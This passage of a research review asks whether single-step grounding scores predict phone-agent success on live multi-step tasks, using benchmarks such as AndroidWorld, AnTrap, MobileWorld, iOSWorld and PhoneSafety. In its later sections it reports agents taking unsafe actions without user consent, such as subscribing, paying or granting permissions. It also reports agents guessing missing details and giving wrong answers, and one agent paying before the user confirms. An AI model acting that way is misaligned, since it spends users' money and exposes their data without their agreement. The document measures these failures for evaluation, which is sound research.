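Under the formula, the ratio between the two columns is roughly the share of errors that an agent repairs. This is 59% for GUI-Owl-7B, 77% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and nearly all for MobileRun, a framework that adds checking and replanning around a model. Four in five is therefore plausible for a good agent, though it may be too high for phone use in general. Lim and colleagues included only recoverable errors, which may exclude mistakes such as sending a message or completing a payment. The sample is also small, and the agents were continuing attempts they had not started.

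### Models with scores on both tests

The simplest way to check whether grounding predicts task success is to compare models tested on both. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. PACT is their own method, which they applied to Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2, phone items | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.2% | 30.0% |
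| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.0% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 93.6% | 33.0% |
| PACT | 96.0% | 69.0% |

The first four models' grounding scores are within 2.4 points of each other, or about 12 phone items, but their task success ranges from 30% to 58%. UI-TARS-7B-SFT finds the most targets of the four but completes the second-fewest tasks. The correlation between grounding and task success is 0.74 across all five models and 0.32 without PACT. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

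Including UI-Venus-1.5-8B would strengthen the pattern. It hit about 96% of all ScreenSpot-v2 targets in Yuan and colleagues' runs, and He and colleagues list it at 73.7% on AndroidWorld. But the comparison is missing some of the best small agents because Cai and colleagues give no phone grounding score for Step-GUI-8B or GUI-Owl-7B, which complete 67.7% and 66.4% of the tasks.

Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that better grounding caused the higher task success, because newer models tend to have more training of every kind, including in planning, typing and deciding when to stop.

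Grounding still matters despite the weak relationship. A model that found only 20% of targets, as GPT-4o did on the whole test in Fu and colleagues' comparison, could hardly operate a phone from screenshots alone. But every model in the table finds more than 90% of the phone targets, so the remaining differences in grounding are small, and differences in other skills can easily outweigh them.

The choice of live test matters as well. AndroidLab, another test on an Android emulator, has 138 tasks. He and colleagues list scores on both tests.

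| Model | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 90.5% | 75.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7% | 55.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 35.5% |
| MobileWeave-8B | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.4% | 43.2% |

MobileWeave-8B is Qwen3-VL-8B trained further on automatically generated phone tasks. It scores 13 points below GUI-Owl-1.5-8B on AndroidWorld but 29 points above it on AndroidLab. A single grounding score can't predict both results, because the agents' order reverses between the two live tests.

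Success rates are also lower outside the emulator. *HyMobileAgent*'s agent completes 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but 42.0% of those in a test on physical phones with Chinese apps. In *AndroidDaily* (2026), a test of realistic phone workflows, the strongest model completes 62.0%. The tasks differ as well as the devices, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using a real phone. But they suggest that an agent scoring near 90% on AndroidWorld would do worse on the apps people use every day.

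### Changing only the grounding model

A better experiment keeps the planner fixed and replaces the model that finds the tap point. *GoClick* reports a similar experiment on recorded tasks, in which GPT-4o's step success more than doubled when a small grounding model supplied the positions.

There is less evidence of this kind from live tasks. Gou and colleagues paired GPT-4o with their grounding model, UGround, and completed 44.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks. *Ponder & Press* also used GPT-4o as the planner and completed 34.5%. Its grounding model had scored 11 points lower on ScreenSpot than the 7-billion-parameter UGround. The gap in task success was similar, at nearly 10 points, but the two agents also had different prompts and procedures, which could have contributed to it.

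Those results date from when grounding models still missed many ordinary targets. For 2026, the closest comparison is on desktop computers. Fu and colleagues built an agent in which Claude Opus 4.7 chose the actions and their repeated-cropping procedure found the screen positions. It scored 86.8% on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a live desktop test, compared with 78.6% for Pointer Agent, which uses the same Claude model.

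| OSWorld tasks | Pointer Agent | Agent with repeated cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Several apps | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Better grounding is a plausible reason, because cropping raised the same model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 57.4% to 82.3%. But Pointer Agent is a different system, and Fu and colleagues credit the agent design built around the model. Running their agent once with cropping and once with Claude's direct clicks would isolate the effect of grounding. The gain might be smaller on a phone, where targets take up more of the screen and cropping helps less.

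### Equal grounding, different task success

PACT provides stronger evidence because Cai and colleagues trained four versions of one model and tested each on both ScreenSpot-v2 and AndroidWorld. The method addresses mismatches between an agent's plan and its actions. In one example, the model's reasoning correctly called for tapping a visible plus button, but its action launched an app.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this worse. The model writes several replies to the same screen, and training makes replies with good actions more likely and the others less likely. If a reply contains a good plan and a bad action, training makes both less likely.

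PACT first looks for replies where the plan agrees with a human's recorded action but the model's own action doesn't. It then removes the penalty from the words that state the plan and trains the model to prefer the recorded action over its own when both follow the same reasoning. The finished agent still gives one reply per step, with no extra checking.

All four versions started from the same copy of Qwen3.5-9B and trained on the same 10,000 phone examples. The first used ordinary reinforcement learning. The second also learned to replace wrong actions, whether or not the plan was right. The third replaced wrong actions only when the plan was right, and the fourth, PACT, added the protection for good plans.

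| Training | ScreenSpot-v2 phone hits, of 501 | AndroidWorld tasks, of 116 | Actions that match the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 460 (91.8%) | 70 (60.3%) | 83.7% |
| Replace any wrong action | 481 (96.0%) | 71 (61.2%) | 80.0% |
| Replace wrong actions after good plans | 478 (95.4%) | 73 (62.9%) | 86.4% |
| PACT | 481 (96.0%) | 80 (69.0%) | 89.7% |

The last column comes from AndroidControl steps where the model received only the goal.

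Replacing any wrong action brought 21 more hits on ScreenSpot-v2 than the first version but only one more completed live task. PACT, the last version, had the same number of hits as the second and completed nine more tasks. An evaluator who looked only at ScreenSpot-v2 would therefore miss the larger improvement on live tasks.

A likely reason is that the second version learned to produce the recorded action even when its own plan called for a different one. Its actions matched its plans less often than before. This mismatch does no harm when test items are independent, but in a live task the agent's next decision depends on its own account of what it has just done.

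In many of the original mismatches, the model chose the wrong type of action rather than the wrong location. This happened in 1,279 AndroidControl steps with ordinary training and 753 with PACT. Cai and colleagues studied 23 screens where the ordinarily trained model had planned correctly but launched an app instead. Given the same plan again, it chose the right action on 13 of them, while the model trained with PACT did so on all 23. ScreenSpot can't detect this weakness because the model only has to give a location and never chooses between tapping, scrolling and opening an app.

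The AndroidWorld difference rests on one trained copy of each version and only 116 tasks. If two versions disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, the uncertainty on their difference would be

1.96 × √(0.2 / 116) ≈ 0.081

or about 8 points, roughly the size of PACT's lead over the second version. The desktop results make chance a less likely explanation. Cai and colleagues repeated the training for desktop agents, and the four versions finished in the same order, completing 151, 152, 157 and 163 of OSWorld's 369 tasks.

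### Why a model that grounds well still taps the wrong thing

He et al. ran Qwen3-VL-8B twice through AndroidWorld and AndroidLab to see where the agent went wrong. They labeled each failed attempt with the earliest error that the agent never corrected.

| Decisive error | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 47 | 45 |
| Reasoning and planning | 45 | 65 |
| Reaching the right function | 14 | 26 |
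| Missing or wrong detail | 16 | 21 |
| All failures | 122 of 232 attempts | 157 of 276 attempts |

Visual grounding was the most common problem for Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld, at 39% of failures. The model scored 92% on ScreenSpot-v2's phone items, and repeated taps explain much of the apparent discrepancy. If an agent misses 7.6% of its targets and a task needs six taps, 38% of attempts will contain at least one miss. That is more than the 20% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts that failed because of grounding, so the two results are compatible even if live screens are no harder than ScreenSpot's.

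Grounding may well be harder on live screens than on test screenshots. In a live task, the model has to write its own description of the target instead of receiving a clear instruction, and it may need to pick one row from a list of similar entries or tap a switch whose label sits beside it. Controlled tests also show errors when icons look alike or when an instruction identifies the target by its relation to another element.

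"Visual grounding" also covers more here than it does in ScreenSpot. The label includes misreading text or numbers on the screen, which a location test doesn't measure, and even some errors that look more like losing track of the task. In MobileWorld, another live phone test that He and colleagues used, the agent had to unfollow all but three accounts on a social network. After each successful tap, the button changed to "Follow", and the model found the button and tapped it again, which undid its work.

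GPT-6 Astra labelled each attempt using its instructions, screenshots, actions and final check. To test the labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 50 failures from MobileWorld without seeing the model's answers. The model's labels matched one researcher's on 94% of these failures and the other's on 96%, while the two researchers' labels matched each other on 90%. This agreement is good, but nobody did the same check on AndroidWorld or AndroidLab.

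The categories also assign a single cause to each attempt, even though some attempts may have had several. A tap on the wrong menu entry could be a grounding error if the model meant to tap the right one, or a planning error if it didn't, and the model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show which. The difference between 47 and 45 therefore isn't meaningful, but it is fairly safe to say that both kinds of error are common.

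Training on whole tasks reduced both types of failure, but not equally. On AndroidWorld, MobileWeave-8B had 36 visual grounding failures and 42 reasoning and planning failures. He and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to find elements in unfamiliar apps. It may instead have become better at tracking what its earlier taps had done, which would also reduce the number of failures labelled as visual grounding. Running both models on ScreenSpot-v2 would help distinguish between these explanations.

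## Which behaviours appear only over several steps

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to book a hotel room and, halfway through, a full-screen advertisement for a membership scheme covers the app. 科技行者's *手机弹窗骗过了AI，也骗过了我们所有人的预期* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, opens with a person who tries to close such an advertisement, taps the wrong spot and ends up with a subscription instead of a room. To avoid the same result, an agent has to make a series of decisions, and a grounding item can test only two of them.

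| Moment in the booking | What the agent has to decide | Can a grounding item test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement appears | whether it has anything to do with the booking | no |
| The agent wants to close it | where the small X is | yes |
| The tap opens "Join now" instead | that something went wrong, and how to get back | no |
| The booking page returns | which dates and room it had already chosen | no |
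| Two rooms fit the request | whether to ask the user | no |
| The payment page opens | where the "Pay" button is | yes |
| The payment page is still open | whether to pay without asking | no |
| A booking number appears | whether the task is finished | no |

A single-step test item built from the advertisement would pair its screenshot with an instruction such as "close the advertisement". The person who wrote that instruction has already decided that the advertisement is in the way, which the agent would have to work out itself in a multi-step task.

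### Noticing and repairing a mistaken tap

A grounding test never executes the tap, so the model never receives the screen that follows a miss. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) caused errors on purpose to test repair. Their benchmark, AnTrap, has 236 live tasks on an emulated phone, 116 from AndroidWorld and 120 new ones. While the agent works, the software introduces a problem, called a trap, that still allows the task to be completed. One trap imitates a mistaken tap by moving the agent's coordinates by 20 to 50 pixels before the phone receives them, according to 科技行者. Others freeze the screen for several steps, push the agent into a loop, or open a pop-up.

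The table shows task success with each trap. The scores are Pass@3, which normally means a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Agent | No trap | Shifted tap | Frozen screen | Loop | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | – | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 69.9% | 63.1% | 61.9% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 68.6% | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
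| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 59.3% | 42.4% | 35.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.7% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 36.9% | 59.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 17.8% | 23.7% | 20.8% | 28.0% |

Shifted taps had little effect on most agents' results, but the shift may have been too small to test their ability to recover. The bell icon in the earlier example is 100 pixels wide, so a tap aimed at its centre would still hit it if shifted 45 pixels sideways. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking even did slightly better with shifted taps than without, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

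Frozen screens and loops did more harm. Each screen looks normal by itself, so the agent can detect the problem only by noticing that its last few actions achieved nothing. People lost about one point when the screen froze, while GUI-Owl-7B lost 21.

Gan and colleagues then trained GUI-Owl-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed task. They trained one copy without traps and ten others with a single kind of trap each.

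| Trap in the test | Before training | Trained without traps | Trained with the same trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of ten copies) |
| Shifted tap | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| Pop-up | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Frozen screen | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Loop | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

Even direct practice with loops barely helped. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the model relying too much on the current screen and too little on earlier steps. They did not try training it on demonstrations of recovery, which might work better than a reward given only at the end of the task.

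### Handling pop-ups and advertisements

To deal with a pop-up, an agent must recognise that it is irrelevant, close it and return to the interrupted task. Only closing the pop-up resembles an item in a grounding test. For AnTrap, Gan and colleagues wrote an app that opens pop-ups over whatever the agent is doing. The text comes from a template or from a language model that adapts it to the app on the screen. *RealGUINoise*, the live test by Wu and colleagues, imitates two other common interruptions, an incoming call and a full-screen promotion that appears when an app opens.

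In AnTrap, pop-ups lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about nine points and GUI-Owl-7B's by about 20, but did not lower people's scores. Training with pop-ups raised GUI-Owl-7B's success on those tasks by 11 points. More than half of that gain may be general improvement, since the trained copies also gained about six points on tasks without traps.

Gan and colleagues conclude that reasoning before each action doesn't make agents more robust, because reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model lose about the same number of points on average across all the traps. But the effect of reasoning can depend on the trap. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 14 points with pop-ups without reasoning and only three with it, whereas with loops it lost four points without reasoning and 26 with it. Perhaps reasoning helps a model recognise that an advertisement is irrelevant but also leads it to justify repeating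 the same action. This is only a guess, because the other pairs of models don't show such a clear pattern.

### Carrying information between screens and apps

To book a hotel near a meeting, an agent may have to read the address in an email and remember it until it has to enter a location in the booking app. Single-step grounding tests don't measure this kind of memory because each item uses only one screen.

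*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 imitation iPhone apps filled with the data of one fictional person, Jordan Avery. A takeaway order in one app appears as a charge in the banking app and as a receipt in the email app. Of the 133 tasks, 27 use one app and 60 require the agent to carry information across two to eight apps. In one of these, the agent must find Jordan's latest Chipotle order, the matching card charge and the emailed receipt, and write down any difference in price. The other 46 tasks require the agent to infer a habit from the data, such as Jordan's most common taxi route. A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judged the runs and agreed with people's judgements on 89% of a sample of 128.

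| Agent | Input | One app | Several apps | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | screenshots | 70.4% | 20.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | screenshots and element list | 81.5% | 36.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | screenshots | 77.8% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | screenshots and element list | 92.6% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | screenshots | 63.0% | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | screenshots and element list | 81.5% | 26.7% | 32.6% |

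The element list, which is similar to Android's view hierarchy, comes from a developer tool that ordinary iPhone apps can't use. The screenshot-only rows are therefore closer to what a real product could do.

Much of the drop from one app to several could come from the length of the tasks rather than from failures of memory. Claude Opus 4.6 completes 70.4% of single-app tasks from screenshots alone, so if a four-app task were like four of these in a row, it would complete about 25% (0.704⁴) even with a perfect memory. Switching apps is also difficult in itself. In about 70% of the tasks that Opus could complete only with the element list, its attempt from screenshots had gone wrong on the home screen or while switching apps. iPhones have no universal back button, and 科技行者's *卡内基梅隆大学造了26个假App，测试AI手机助手有多懂你* (2026) reports that the swipe that replaces it made up only 133 of the agents' 12,255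 swipes.

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer cases of forgetting in its 201 live tasks. One agent had to rename every file in a folder. After several files, it lost track of which ones it had done and started renaming them again, which ruined the result. An agent can fail this way even when every tap hits its target.

To supply the missing memory, *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Google, gave an agent a short list of notes that it could edit at every step and a store of lessons from earlier tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 67 of MobileWorld's 117 ordinary tasks, compared with 63 for an agent that had the same prompts but neither the notes nor the lessons. Across the ordinary tasks and those that require asking the user a question, Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from the additions and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost three points.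 The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the notes. But memory aids of this kind seem to matter less for the strongest models.

### Recognising that a task is finished or impossible

A grounding item ends after one answer, so it can't show whether an agent would stop at the right time. Recorded-task tests do include the decision to stop, and small models often get it wrong. Jang and colleagues examined all 422 failures in live use by the five commercial models that had the element list. They sorted these failures by when the agent stopped and how much of the task it had done.

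| How the attempt ended | One app | Several apps | Habits | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used all 50 steps | 14% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| Stopped early with less than two-thirds done | 38% | 21% | 31% | 26% |
| Stopped early with at least two-thirds done | 48% | 24% | 18% | 23% |

On single-app tasks, nearly half the failures came from agents that completed most of the steps but stopped too soon. For example, an agent might book the hotel but stop before adding the booking to the calendar.

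Running out of steps is harder to interpret, because an agent may have been stuck or still making progress. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was stuck on one task, where it made 38 identical swipes in a row. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 17% of the habit tasks by step 30 and 54% by step 50, so a higher limit might have let it complete more.

None of these benchmarks measures how well agents recognise an impossible task. MobileWorld lets the agent declare a task infeasible, but its annotators completed every task themselves to make sure it was possible. Jang and colleagues did the same, and AnTrap's traps always leave a way through. An agent that never gives up therefore loses no points for it on any of them. On a real phone, the hotel the user asked for may be full, and an agent that never gives up might book a different one.

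### Asking the user when the request is ambiguous

Whether an agent should ask the user a question depends on what it could find out by itself. If the user says "email Kevin", the address may be in the contacts, in an old message or nowhere on the phone, and the agent can't tell which from a single screenshot.

MobileWorld has 45 tasks in which the agent has to ask the user for a missing detail. Annotators wrote a complete request, such as one to email kevin_zhang@example.com, and then removed a necessary detail, leaving only "Kevin". They checked that the detail wasn't anywhere on the phone. A second language model, GPT-4.1, plays the user. It has the missing detail and instructions to refuse questions unrelated to the task.

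The table combines results from Kong and colleagues with results from *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The same Alibaba laboratory made MobileWorld and the MAI-UI models, and trained MAI-UI to ask questions.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks (116) | Tasks that need a question (45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with UI-Ins-7B | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with UI-Ins-7B | 47.8% | 37.8% |
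| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | 55.6% | 24.4% |
| MAI-UI-235B | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| MAI-UI-32B | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 27.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.9% | 6.7% |

The first three agents used the same grounding model, UI-Ins-7B, to find the tap points, and they completed similar shares of the ordinary tasks. But GPT-5 completed 28 of the 45 ambiguous tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro completed only 11. Gemini asked roughly one question for every three ambiguous tasks, and GPT-5 asked slightly more than one per task. Grounding scores don't predict success on the ambiguous tasks. MAI-UI-8B and MAI-UI-32B scored 95.5% and 96.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 but were 24 points apart on these tasks.

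Agents that don't ask the user for missing information tend to guess it. When a user asked for the driving distance from their home town to Tianjin, one agent entered Shanghai as the home town and reported the wrong distance.

An agent could do well on these 45 tasks by asking about everything, so Kong and colleagues also calculate a score that penalises unnecessary questions:

interaction quality = (sum of sᵢ / cᵢ) / (45 + u)

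The sum runs over the ambiguous tasks. Here sᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, cᵢ is the number of questions it asked in that task, and u is the number of other tasks where it asked a question. An ambiguous task in which the agent asked no question adds nothing to the sum. An agent that completed every ambiguous task with one question, but also asked needless questions in 45 other tasks, would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.40 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19.

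More recent results show the same split. Wang and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 58.1% on ordinary tasks and 22.7% on ambiguous ones. Their own agent, using the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, reached 68.2% on the ambiguous tasks. Part of its success may come from a rule in its prompt that it must ask the user immediately when a detail such as a phone number is missing, without searching the phone first. This rule suits MobileWorld because the annotators made sure that searching would fail. Real users would probably find it annoying to be asked for an address that is already in their contacts.

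*iPrefBench* (2026) comes closer to this everyday judgement. It adds a simulated user and an action for asking questions to the 26 iPhone apps, and gives the agent a history of what Jordan has done on the phone. The agent can learn some preferences from that history, so it has a reason to check there before asking.

### Pausing or declining before a risky action

A model passes a grounding item with the instruction "tap Pay" by finding the button, whether or not the user agreed to the payment. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhoneSafety, which tests how agents decide whether to take such actions. It consists of 700 risky moments from more than 130 apps, in which the next action could make a payment, grant a permission, send private information or obey a harmful request. In one, the user wants to download a song and the screen offers a paid subscription.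 The safe action is to ask the user instead of subscribing.

Many agents do neither, and instead tap somewhere irrelevant or leave the page. This causes no harm but isn't caution either, so Tang and colleagues count these cases separately. The table covers the 684 moments that they could score automatically.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
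| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B took almost as few unsafe actions as Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because it rarely did anything relevant. Better grounding alone could make such an agent more dangerous, because it would start to tap the buttons it now misses.

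Across the eight agents in the study, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.91) but only weakly with the share of those actions that were safe (0.24). Eight agents are too few for precise correlations, but some differences between individual agents are large. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 53% on ordinary tasks, but MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often.

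As in some recorded-task tests, a tap counts as correct if it lands within a fixed distance of the reference point. On a 1080 by 2400 screen, a tap up to 336 pixels below a "Cancel" button can count as safe, unless the unsafe button is closer. All the cases come from Chinese Android apps, whose permission and payment screens may differ from those elsewhere.

### What history and a "do nothing" answer can add

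PhoneSafety is itself a single-step test. Each item contains one screenshot, the user's request and the recent actions, and the agent proposes one action, which is not executed. This suggests, contrary to the argument so far, that single-step items could cover many of these behaviours if they included some history and accepted answers such as "ask the user", "wait" or "finished".

A single-step test could cover decisions that depend mostly on the current screen. It could show the agent the hotel advertisement with the original booking request, or the payment page with the booking number, and let it choose any action. PhoneSafety suggests that agents often don't even need the history. When Tang and colleagues removed it from 200 cases, the share of actions that were neither safe nor unsafe rose only from 35% to 41%. When they removed the screenshots, it rose to 77%.

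More open-ended items are harder to score because, as with recorded tasks, several answers may be sensible. An agent could close the advertisement with the X or with the back button. In PhoneSafety, 98 of the 2,390 actions in the "neither" category were questions to the user when the reference answer was a particular tap. Counting these questions as safe raised one agent's safe rate by almost five points.

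Adding history to a single-step item helps less with testing memory and recovery. If the item states the dates the agent chose earlier, the agent doesn't have to remember them. An item could show three failed taps on a frozen screen and check whether the agent tries something else, but the agent would not have made those taps itself. The item would not show how often the agent gets stuck this way, or whether it would go back to the same button two steps later.

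An agent can also respond sensibly at first and still fail the task. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, another agent that Kong and colleagues tested, asked an average of 1.2 questions per ambiguous task, more than GPT-5, but completed only about a third of those tasks. Many of its questions would have earned credit on single-step items. The same problem arises with refusals. *PhoneHarness* (2026), a live test, labels each safety task as one the agent should carry out directly, confirm first or never do automatically. It then checks whether the agent acted before the user confirmed, or changed something on the phone after refusing. An agent that asks permission to pay for the hotel and then pays without waiting for an answer would pass the single-step item and fail the live test.
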